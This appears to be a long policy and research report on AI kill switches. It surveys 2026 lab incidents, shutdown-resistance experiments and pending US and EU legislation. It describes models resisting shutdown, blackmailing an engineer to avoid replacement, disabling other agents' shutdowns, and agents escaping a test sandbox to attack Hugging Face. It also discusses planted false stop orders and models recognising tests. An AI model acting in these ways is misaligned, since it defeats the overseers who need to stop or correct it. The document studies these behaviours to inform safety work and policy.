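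Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the metaphor and told Hall that it is "reductive" to describe such a complex web of connected technologies as having a single kill switch. Nitzberg says that people have to decide when to use the switch, possibly before they have all the information. Kahana thinks that companies without the right policies "have no prayer."

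The record from 2026 supports them, since OpenAI had the means to stop the June run but no rule that required it. It is more useful to ask who is on call, what they must do when an alert comes in, and when they last practised than to ask whether a company has a switch, which is the question the word encourages. The metaphor still has some value, because a factory worker can press an emergency stop without first proving that the machine is dangerous, and OpenAI's new rule gives its staff something close to that permission.

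People also disable safety devices that annoy them. A boat's kill cord is meant to stop the engine if the driver falls overboard, but some owners tie it to the boat instead of to themselves, and some have died as a result. AI staff who face a false alarm every night may find a similar way around the alarm. A company should therefore record every alert its staff overrule, and someone outside the team should read the record.

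### Whether a company would use it

OpenAI's training pauses are some of the best evidence on Vermeer's doubt that companies would use a kill switch, and they partly contradict him.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It also slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this could be the first time a frontier company has committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. A White House official said OpenAI volunteered the information.

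Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks in training some unreleased models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent queried a public chatbot. So companies will sometimes accept a delay even when competition is fierce.

The circumstances made the pause easier, however. By August the whole industry knew about the Hugging Face breach, and carrying on as before might have done OpenAI more harm, through a damaged reputation and new regulation, than losing two weeks of training. Its main rival was also slowing down. The pause was only partial, so OpenAI gave up some future progress but kept the business that was bringing in money. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

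These pauses were also planned by a company with time to think, unlike an emergency stop. The closest thing to a test of an emergency stop was the alert on 27 June. Staff let the run continue, even though nobody outside OpenAI knew about the alert, the run had no customers, and stopping it would have caused little disruption. The September pause was a real improvement, because a much smaller leak triggered it. The change may reflect better rules or two months of bad publicity. If it was the publicity, the effect could fade.

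None of this shows whether a company would switch off a paid product over an alarm that might be false. The closest case is Fable 5, which went offline for 18 days because of export controls, not by Anthropic's choice.

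## Whether a model would let itself be switched off

Even if a company is willing to use its kill switch, the model could prevent or delay the shutdown, behavior known as shutdown resistance. It played no known part in the 2026 incidents, so the evidence about it comes from theory and from experiments in which researchers record what a model does when told to stop.

### Why shutdown gets in the way of a goal

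A machine can try to avoid being switched off even if it has no wish to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, it can't deliver the coffee, so it is more likely to succeed if it keeps people away from the switch. Most other goals would give the robot the same reason to do this. Theorists therefore call self-preservation "instrumentally convergent", meaning that it is useful for achieving many different goals.

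This simple argument has gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals at once. If one of them is respect for what people want, staying switched on would help with some goals but work against that one, and nobody can tell whether the agent would resist shutdown without knowing how much weight it gives each goal. He adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with those goals would have some reason to accept shutdown if it was about to cause one.

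The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a more formal version of the argument. He proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it expects a better result from staying on. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk but drops it on command. Training might similarly lead a model to accept shutdown when ordered, even if it would prefer by default to stay on, though the example doesn't prove that it will.

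### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a machine could have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount, U, to a person. The robot wants what is good for the person but isn't sure what U is. It has three choices:

- Act at once, bypassing the person. This is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
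- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, by proposing the action and leaving the person free to allow it or press the switch.

A person who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The result of deferring is then U or 0, whichever is larger, and on average it is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the robot could get from its other two choices:

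E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The larger of U and 0 is never below either one, so its average is at least 0 and at least the average of U. The robot therefore loses nothing by deferring, and it gains something whenever it is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20.

Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

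Switching off: 0

Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth less:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

Deferring still beats switching off as long as e is below about 43%. If the person decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. The person's decision is useful to the robot only if it carries some information about U, so the robot has no such reason to leave a switch working when lightning might trip it at random.

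Now make the robot confident. The stakes are the same, but it gives the good outcome a 99% chance and the bad one 1%.

Acting: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7

Deferring: 0.99 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.01 × (−20) × e = 9.9 − 10.1e

Deferring beats acting only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.2 ÷ 10.1, or about 2%. This robot would therefore bypass a person who is right 95% of the time, even though that person is a good judge by most standards.

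The confident robot and the doubtful one both act only for the person's benefit. But a person who never made mistakes could improve the confident robot's result by only 0.2, and a small amount of human error cancels that gain. Such confidence is sometimes justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

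But 99% is the robot's own estimate. If the true chance of a good outcome is 60%, the robot will still act, expecting a value of 9.7, although the action's true expected value is −2. People most need the switch when a machine is confident and wrong, which is also when the machine has the least reason to leave the switch working. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) restates the condition as a robot being too certain of what the person wants and knowing that the person is irrational.

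Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines a suitable amount of doubt about their objectives. This is good advice but hard to apply to a language model, because nobody specifies its objective as a utility U with a probability distribution. The game also assumes that the machine is trying to serve the person, so a model that had learned in training to pursue high test scores would not have the same reason to defer.

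### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid its operator if the operator keeps stopping it before it collects its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines conditions under which interruptions do not teach an agent to prevent them or seek them out. It proves that one standard learning method, Q-learning, already meets these conditions and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action it could take next, even if an operator then forces a different one, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions distort its estimates. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* describes the general idea as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. Such an agent has no reason to resist the switch or to protect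 it, so it might break the switch by accident. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs also cover only what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language model can work out from one sentence that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished, even if nobody has ever interrupted it.

### Palisade's tests and the effect of a clear order

Palisade Research, which also ran the self-replication tests, published its first shutdown results in 2025 and extended them later. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models fetch and answer maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that fetching the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports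 more than 100,000 trials across the whole series.

The models had been told to do the maths but not to accept the shutdown, which might have explained their resistance, so Palisade added an instruction to comply. When this was in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when Palisade specified that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2% only when Palisade gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction."

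The stricter wording did not always work. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% with it, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade also varied where the order appeared, putting it either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The difference in position probably explains most of the gap between 2% and 97%. If the higher figure comes from the system prompt, that is awkward for developers, who would naturally put a permanent rule about shutdown there.

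Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were still ambiguous and built their own version of the test, described in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They used a stricter measure, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
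|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Compliance came before the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance; the shutdown came after the task was finished | 100% |

The same clarified instructions stopped all resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs. Telling the models that they were about to be wiped did not bring any resistance back, as it should have if they had been trying to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish the job and did not know which instruction took priority. They regard the resistance as a risk of accidents rather than evidence that the models have aims of their own, and they do not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

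Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it often took the warning for part of a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where it had advance notice and still failed to comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was the real challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end if you take the key may just be part of the game. A reader disagreed, arguing that it would be strange to hide your pen during a maths quiz if someone had told you to let them take it.

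Another reader thought this explanation conceded the point, because theorists have always expected machines to resist shutdown when it blocks their task, even without a lasting survival drive. To this reader, a model that works this out afresh in every session is about as dangerous as one that always wants to live. The reply was that people who set a goal in words can also limit it in words. This is the main disagreement, and the 100% results support the reply for the models tested so far, but they come from one short task with little at stake. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30 agents in a test that launched 10,000.

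Thorstad makes several of the same criticisms of Palisade's work. It used a single task with little potential for harm, and most of the cases in which a model still resisted shutdown after a clear order came from one of the 13 models. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from the results. They matter less to someone designing an off switch, who only needs to know that a model may ignore an order to stop and that the order's wording and position can determine whether it does.

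### Threats of replacement

In a test Anthropic reported in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant that learned it would soon be replaced and also learned something embarrassing about the engineer responsible. The model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, according to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail*. Quartz quotes Anthropic as admitting that every version it tested could "be made to act inappropriately" to preserve itself.

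The testers' scenario may have prompted the model's behavior. It contained a threat, a secret and few other ways out, so a model trained on many thrillers may simply have continued the plot. A later Anthropic study found blackmail and similar behavior in models from several developers. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, notes that the company had seen nothing like it in actual use of Claude. The test results show that a model is capable of the behavior, but they give little indication of how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

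Ambiguous instructions explain these results less well than they explain those of Palisade's test. In one variant of the later study, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would pursue the same aims, and most still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic suspected several causes, including the models' bad reasoning about the company's interests and their suspicion of the setup.

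Prompt wording still seems to matter a lot. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation once prompts no longer stressed the goal's importance. The team added that businesses almost never write prompts with that emphasis.

### Models that protect other models

In 2026 Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz used a different design, giving a model an office task such as grading another AI agent's work or clearing a server. Following the instructions would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Greenberg lists the seven models as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 4.7, and reports that they had no instruction or incentive to protect the other agent. Song told Fortune that her team's prompts did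 not stress finishing the task either.

All seven models protected the other agent at least some of the time, and Google's models did so most often. Gizmodo's *LLMs will protect each other if threatened* reports that in 99.7% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with. According to the Jerusalem Post, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when another agent was present, compared with 1% when it was alone. The rate for a model alone is reassuring, but the rate with another agent present is less so, because about 1,200 agents were in contact with each other when OpenAI's test went wrong in July.

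These numbers are not very stable. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, generally found the same pattern, including more protection for agents with a good record of cooperation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, perhaps because Google had changed the model in the meantime. The replication left out Gemini 3 Pro, so it did not test the jump from 1% to 31%.

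The replication also tested a popular interpretation of the results. Potter's team had suggested that the models might be showing "something resembling AI solidarity", or else a general reluctance to harm others. The replicators replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would lose their job, and found no significant difference in how much the models protected them, which favours the second explanation. Such reluctance may suit an office assistant, but it would be a flaw in a system whose job is to shut others down. Some Claude models openly refused such tasks on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. Supervisors can deal with an open refusal more easily than with a false report, though the other agent keeps running either way.

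### Current models

The most extensive test of recent models answers several of these objections. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown message partway through and observed what the model did next. They used 50 tasks from each of two standard sets of programming and command-line problems, and 50 recorded sessions with real software developers. They tested seven models with six messages at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the message came from an authorised operator.

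When the signature was available, the agents failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on the programming problems, 3.6% on the command-line problems and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller trial in which the same messages arrived as plain text that the agents could not verify. In another, they planted a false shutdown order in a file or query result that the agent would read, and the correct response was to keep working. The table gives the results for command-line work.

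| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

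Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned orders but none of the ones it could check, so most of the apparent resistance in the middle column may be sensible caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the opposite problem, because anyone who can insert a sentence into a file it reads can probably halt it. If stop messages are unsigned, a lab therefore has to accept either that the model will sometimes ignore its operator or that outsiders can stop it.

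In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures (a little under 1% of all responses there) came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, so doubt about who sent the order cannot explain every failure. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 received a warning about its computing budget with an order to stop at once, and treated it as a reason to hurry. In most failures on the two standard problem sets, the model kept working without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

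The setting was also less contrived than in earlier work. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79 with the shutdown message included, close to the 0.81 for genuine transcripts in a reference set, while the standard problems scored about 0.95 or more. Because these estimates came from other models, they don't establish what the tested models themselves suspected.

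Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped when given a signed order, although earlier models from the same companies had been among the worst in Palisade's test. The two tests are too different to show a trend. Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown, whereas Biyani and colleagues only delivered a message and blocked any further commands. As they point out, an agent that talked its operator out of sending the message would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals that came with the task, not any that a model might have learned in training.

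OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 showed less risky behavior on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, but remarked far more often that it might be in a test. If a model behaves well partly because it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in actual use.

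### Controls that need the model's cooperation

Telling an agent to stop, or to finish safely before it halts, works only if the agent obeys. Using one AI system to shut down another works only if the first system cooperates, and the Berkeley results are a reason to be careful with the "guardian agents" that some companies are considering. An AI monitor could still raise the alarm, with an ordinary program carrying out the shutdown.

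Most of the other layers of a kill switch, from throttling to cutting the power, act on the machines around the model, so they don't need the agent's cooperation. An agent can defeat them only if it already controls those machines, as OpenAI's agents partly did by 19 July, or the accounts that operate the switch. A keep-alive signal doesn't need the agent's cooperation either, as long as its signing key stays secret.

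An operator can combine the two kinds of control by sending a signed request, then ending the program 30 seconds later whatever the agent replies. The delay gives a cooperative agent time to leave its work in order, but it could also let an uncooperative agent do more harm, so the operator should skip the request if the agent is in the middle of an attack. Obedience could also help with a copy on a stranger's computer, which the developer's outside controls can't reach. If the model reliably obeyed signed orders, the copy might still stop if someone could get a message to it, unless whoever held it had trained that obedience out.

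## Who may order a shutdown

As of late November 2026, no American law required AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and Congress had not given any official a specific power to order a shutdown. Several bills would create the requirement, the power, or both. They differ in which systems they cover, what must happen before anyone acts, who decides, what that person may order, and what the penalty is for refusing.

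California's legislature passed SB 1047, the earliest of these bills, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies of published weights on other people's computers. Developers would have needed this ability before training started, and would have had to set out in advance when they would use it. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and, if a violation did harm or threatened public safety, for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30%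 for a repeat offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The events of 2026 make the veto look more harmful. SB 1047 would have covered models in training and under test, probably including research models like the one behind most of the July breach. Under the bill, the staff who received the 27 June alert would also have had a written list of conditions for a shutdown, although OpenAI could have left message boards off it.

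### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

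Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary would have 90 days to turn these requirements into rules. In writing them, the Secretary would have to consider, but not necessarily adopt, milder steps such as throttling the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

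The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which is any of the following when it happens outside testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
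- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include loosening its own safety restrictions and getting at its own weights without permission.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Secretary determined that one had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself because the bill gives the government no access to the company's servers. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance by audit or inspection.

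Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, or take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

By 5 October the bill had at least 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and had not come to a vote, according to the tracker PolicyRisk (2026). It was still with the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in January, but he will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

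### Whether the bill would have covered the July breach

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face and behind an order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June. But the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public about the attack. The June order is more likely to have prompted the bill, which may be why the text fits the July events so badly.

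Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, but most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which had no customers and presumably no revenue. The bill might have covered the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other problem is the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that ExploitGym was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A court might accept either argument. The same question applies to Anthropic's three breaches, which also began in security exercises.

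The deadlines would not have helped much even if the bill had applied. If the alert of 27 June had started the 15-day reporting period, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a report on the attack would have been due on 4 August. By then OpenAI had shut down every version of the model it knew about. An emergency order could at best have sped up the search for the remaining copies.

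As written, the bill covers commercial products that go wrong and would miss most leaks from AI labs. Congress could close most of this gap with a short amendment. It could count any event that reaches a computer outside the company as an incident, even if the event began as a test, and it could make a company that qualifies through its public products responsible for its unreleased models too.

### Suspension under the FRONTIER Act

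Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a much longer bill on the same day, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not anyone sells it. OpenAI's research model would therefore count if its training exceeded that threshold.

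The trigger is much harder to meet. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning that the model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping someone with a weapon, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The agents carried out a cyberattack in July, but it would have been hard to show that the attack was about to cause $1 billion in damage. The best argument would have been that Hugging Face distributes software to many people, so files the agents tampered with could have spread.

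*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. Loss of control must be reported even if it causes no death or damage, and according to the commentary, this includes any model that breaks out of its sandbox. The government would probably have received a report about what happened in July, but might have had no power to order anything.

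An order would come in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it would last at most 45 days. The Secretary would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning if there was no time. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh one. Both kinds would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not get around an order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

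Each violation could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists a second referral to the science committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, as part of a larger package. The main dispute is over state law. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would let stricter state rules stand, but there was still no text a week later. Lieu has promised to reject any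 bill that prevents states from going beyond the federal standard.

### The Senate, California and the European Union

The simplest proposal is the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay.

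The headline makes this sound more decisive than it was, because the Senate never voted on the idea. The bill had poor prospects anyway. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that week that the chance of action before November's elections was essentially gone. Senators said much the same in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

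On 18 September, two days after Paul's objection, Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch is feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order does not require a switch; that would take a new law. Within a week, Newsom named experts to help carry out the order, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the agencies' recommendations could form the basis of a special session of the legislature.

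Another question in the order is whether companies should have to report loss-of-control incidents. California's existing law, SB 53, sets a high threshold for reporting, and most of the 2026 breaches did not meet it.

The European Union has gone further than anyone in the United States. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it when it considers this necessary. The fine for refusing can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this power covers only the EU market, so a company that withdrew its model there could keep running it elsewhere. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it has much the same gap as Lieu's bill.

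| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over $100 million of computing, offered to others, with $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations, released or not | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Trigger | Conditions the developer set in advance | A covered incident outside testing | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commission considers it necessary |
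| Who decides | The developer, or a court | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
| What they may order | Full shutdown of the developer's copies | Anything from suspended accounts to full shutdown | Limits on development, release or internal use | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training cost; 30% for a repeat | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation; prosecution if wilful | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
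| Status in late November 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In committee | In committee | In force |

### The shutdown of June 2026

The United States government has already shut down a frontier model without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Under those rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States.

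The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to cut off everyone worldwide. Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days, which would put its return around the end of June.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein criticised the order in an essay for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument. The order was the first time the government had enforced export controls against a live AI model, and lawyers had not settled whether using a model over the internet is an "export". The government said a trusted partner had shown that a user could get around the model's safeguards and make a cyber weapon, but Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators and shared by competing models.

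Rozenshtein mainly objects that nobody had a standard for deciding between these accounts. The government could treat a frontier model as a national-security asset and switch it off, but had no doctrine for when this was justified. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have this power, with safeguards against arbitrary use. Rozenshtein thinks the order, made amid open political hostility towards Anthropic, was the kind of abuse Amodei had warned about.

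His criticism of the procedure seems right even if the government was right about the danger. There was no agreed test for imposing the order, so Anthropic had no agreed test to pass to have it lifted.

The episode is encouraging in one respect as a demonstration of a kill switch, because the government needed no special chip or access to Anthropic's machines. It could give an order to a company that controlled its own servers and was willing to obey. But the order dealt with access to the model and would not have stopped American staff from running it in a sandbox, so it would have done little about a lab leak.

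Milder controls need to be prepared in advance. The government asked for a partial restriction, but Anthropic could deliver only a complete one. Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular users, which would help with a suspicious account, but sorting users by nationality would still require checking everyone's identity.

### Company, government or outside verifier

Kennedy and Lieu both leave the shutdown controls with the company, which knows what is running and can act fastest, but they disagree about whether anyone else may give the order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what they would shut off and when they would be justified.

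The drawback of leaving the decision to the company alone is that it loses money by stopping. Anthropic's Jack Clark told the BBC in June that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal" (quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*). He wanted more government policy on controlling AI development. The June alert at OpenAI only partly supports him, because staff there had a way to stop and chose not to use it.

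A government order would usually come too late to stop a breach in progress. On 19 July OpenAI's agents were reading stolen secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. In that time the company would have had to tell Homeland Security, and the Secretary would have had to consult two other departments and write an order. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which began about three days after the agents first reached the internet, left little time for an order. The FRONTIER Act would give an outside verifier 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. If a verifier had recognised the danger as soon as the agents got online and taken the full 72 hours, the Secretary would have had about four and a half hours to act before the agents took their first secrets from Hugging Face.

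An official's order would be more useful against a company that knows about a danger and will not stop, or that stops and wants to restart too soon. Unlike emergency response, this does not require the government to act quickly.

Outside verifiers could test beforehand whether the switch works, which neither the company nor the government does well. Lieu's bill provides for inspection only after an emergency order. Newsom's order raises the possibility of having an independent organisation check the switch continuously, according to La Nación's *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca “Apagar la IA”* (2026). A verifier might arrive unannounced, name a model, and time how long the company takes to stop every copy. OpenAI's ten-day search in July suggests that the first results would be poor.

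If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, it would override new state rules on outside verification. Its list of overridden rules does not include a duty to have a kill switch, so California might be able to keep that requirement.

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether it was managing catastrophic risk well enough. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, praises it for making verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, but the Act limits that accountability. A licensed verifier could be sued over a catastrophe it had failed to foresee only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Otherwise, the main sanction is losing the licence.

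Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and does not think private audits are enough. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* focuses more on the risk of a shortage of qualified verifiers, which could let a few firms decide who may compete. It also repeats a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill. Their support does not prove the bill is weak, but a large company can afford verification more easily than a new rival can.

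The best arrangement is probably for the company to operate the switch, an outsider to test it, and the government to have the power to order a shutdown, though that power carries most of the danger.

### Mistaken and abusive orders

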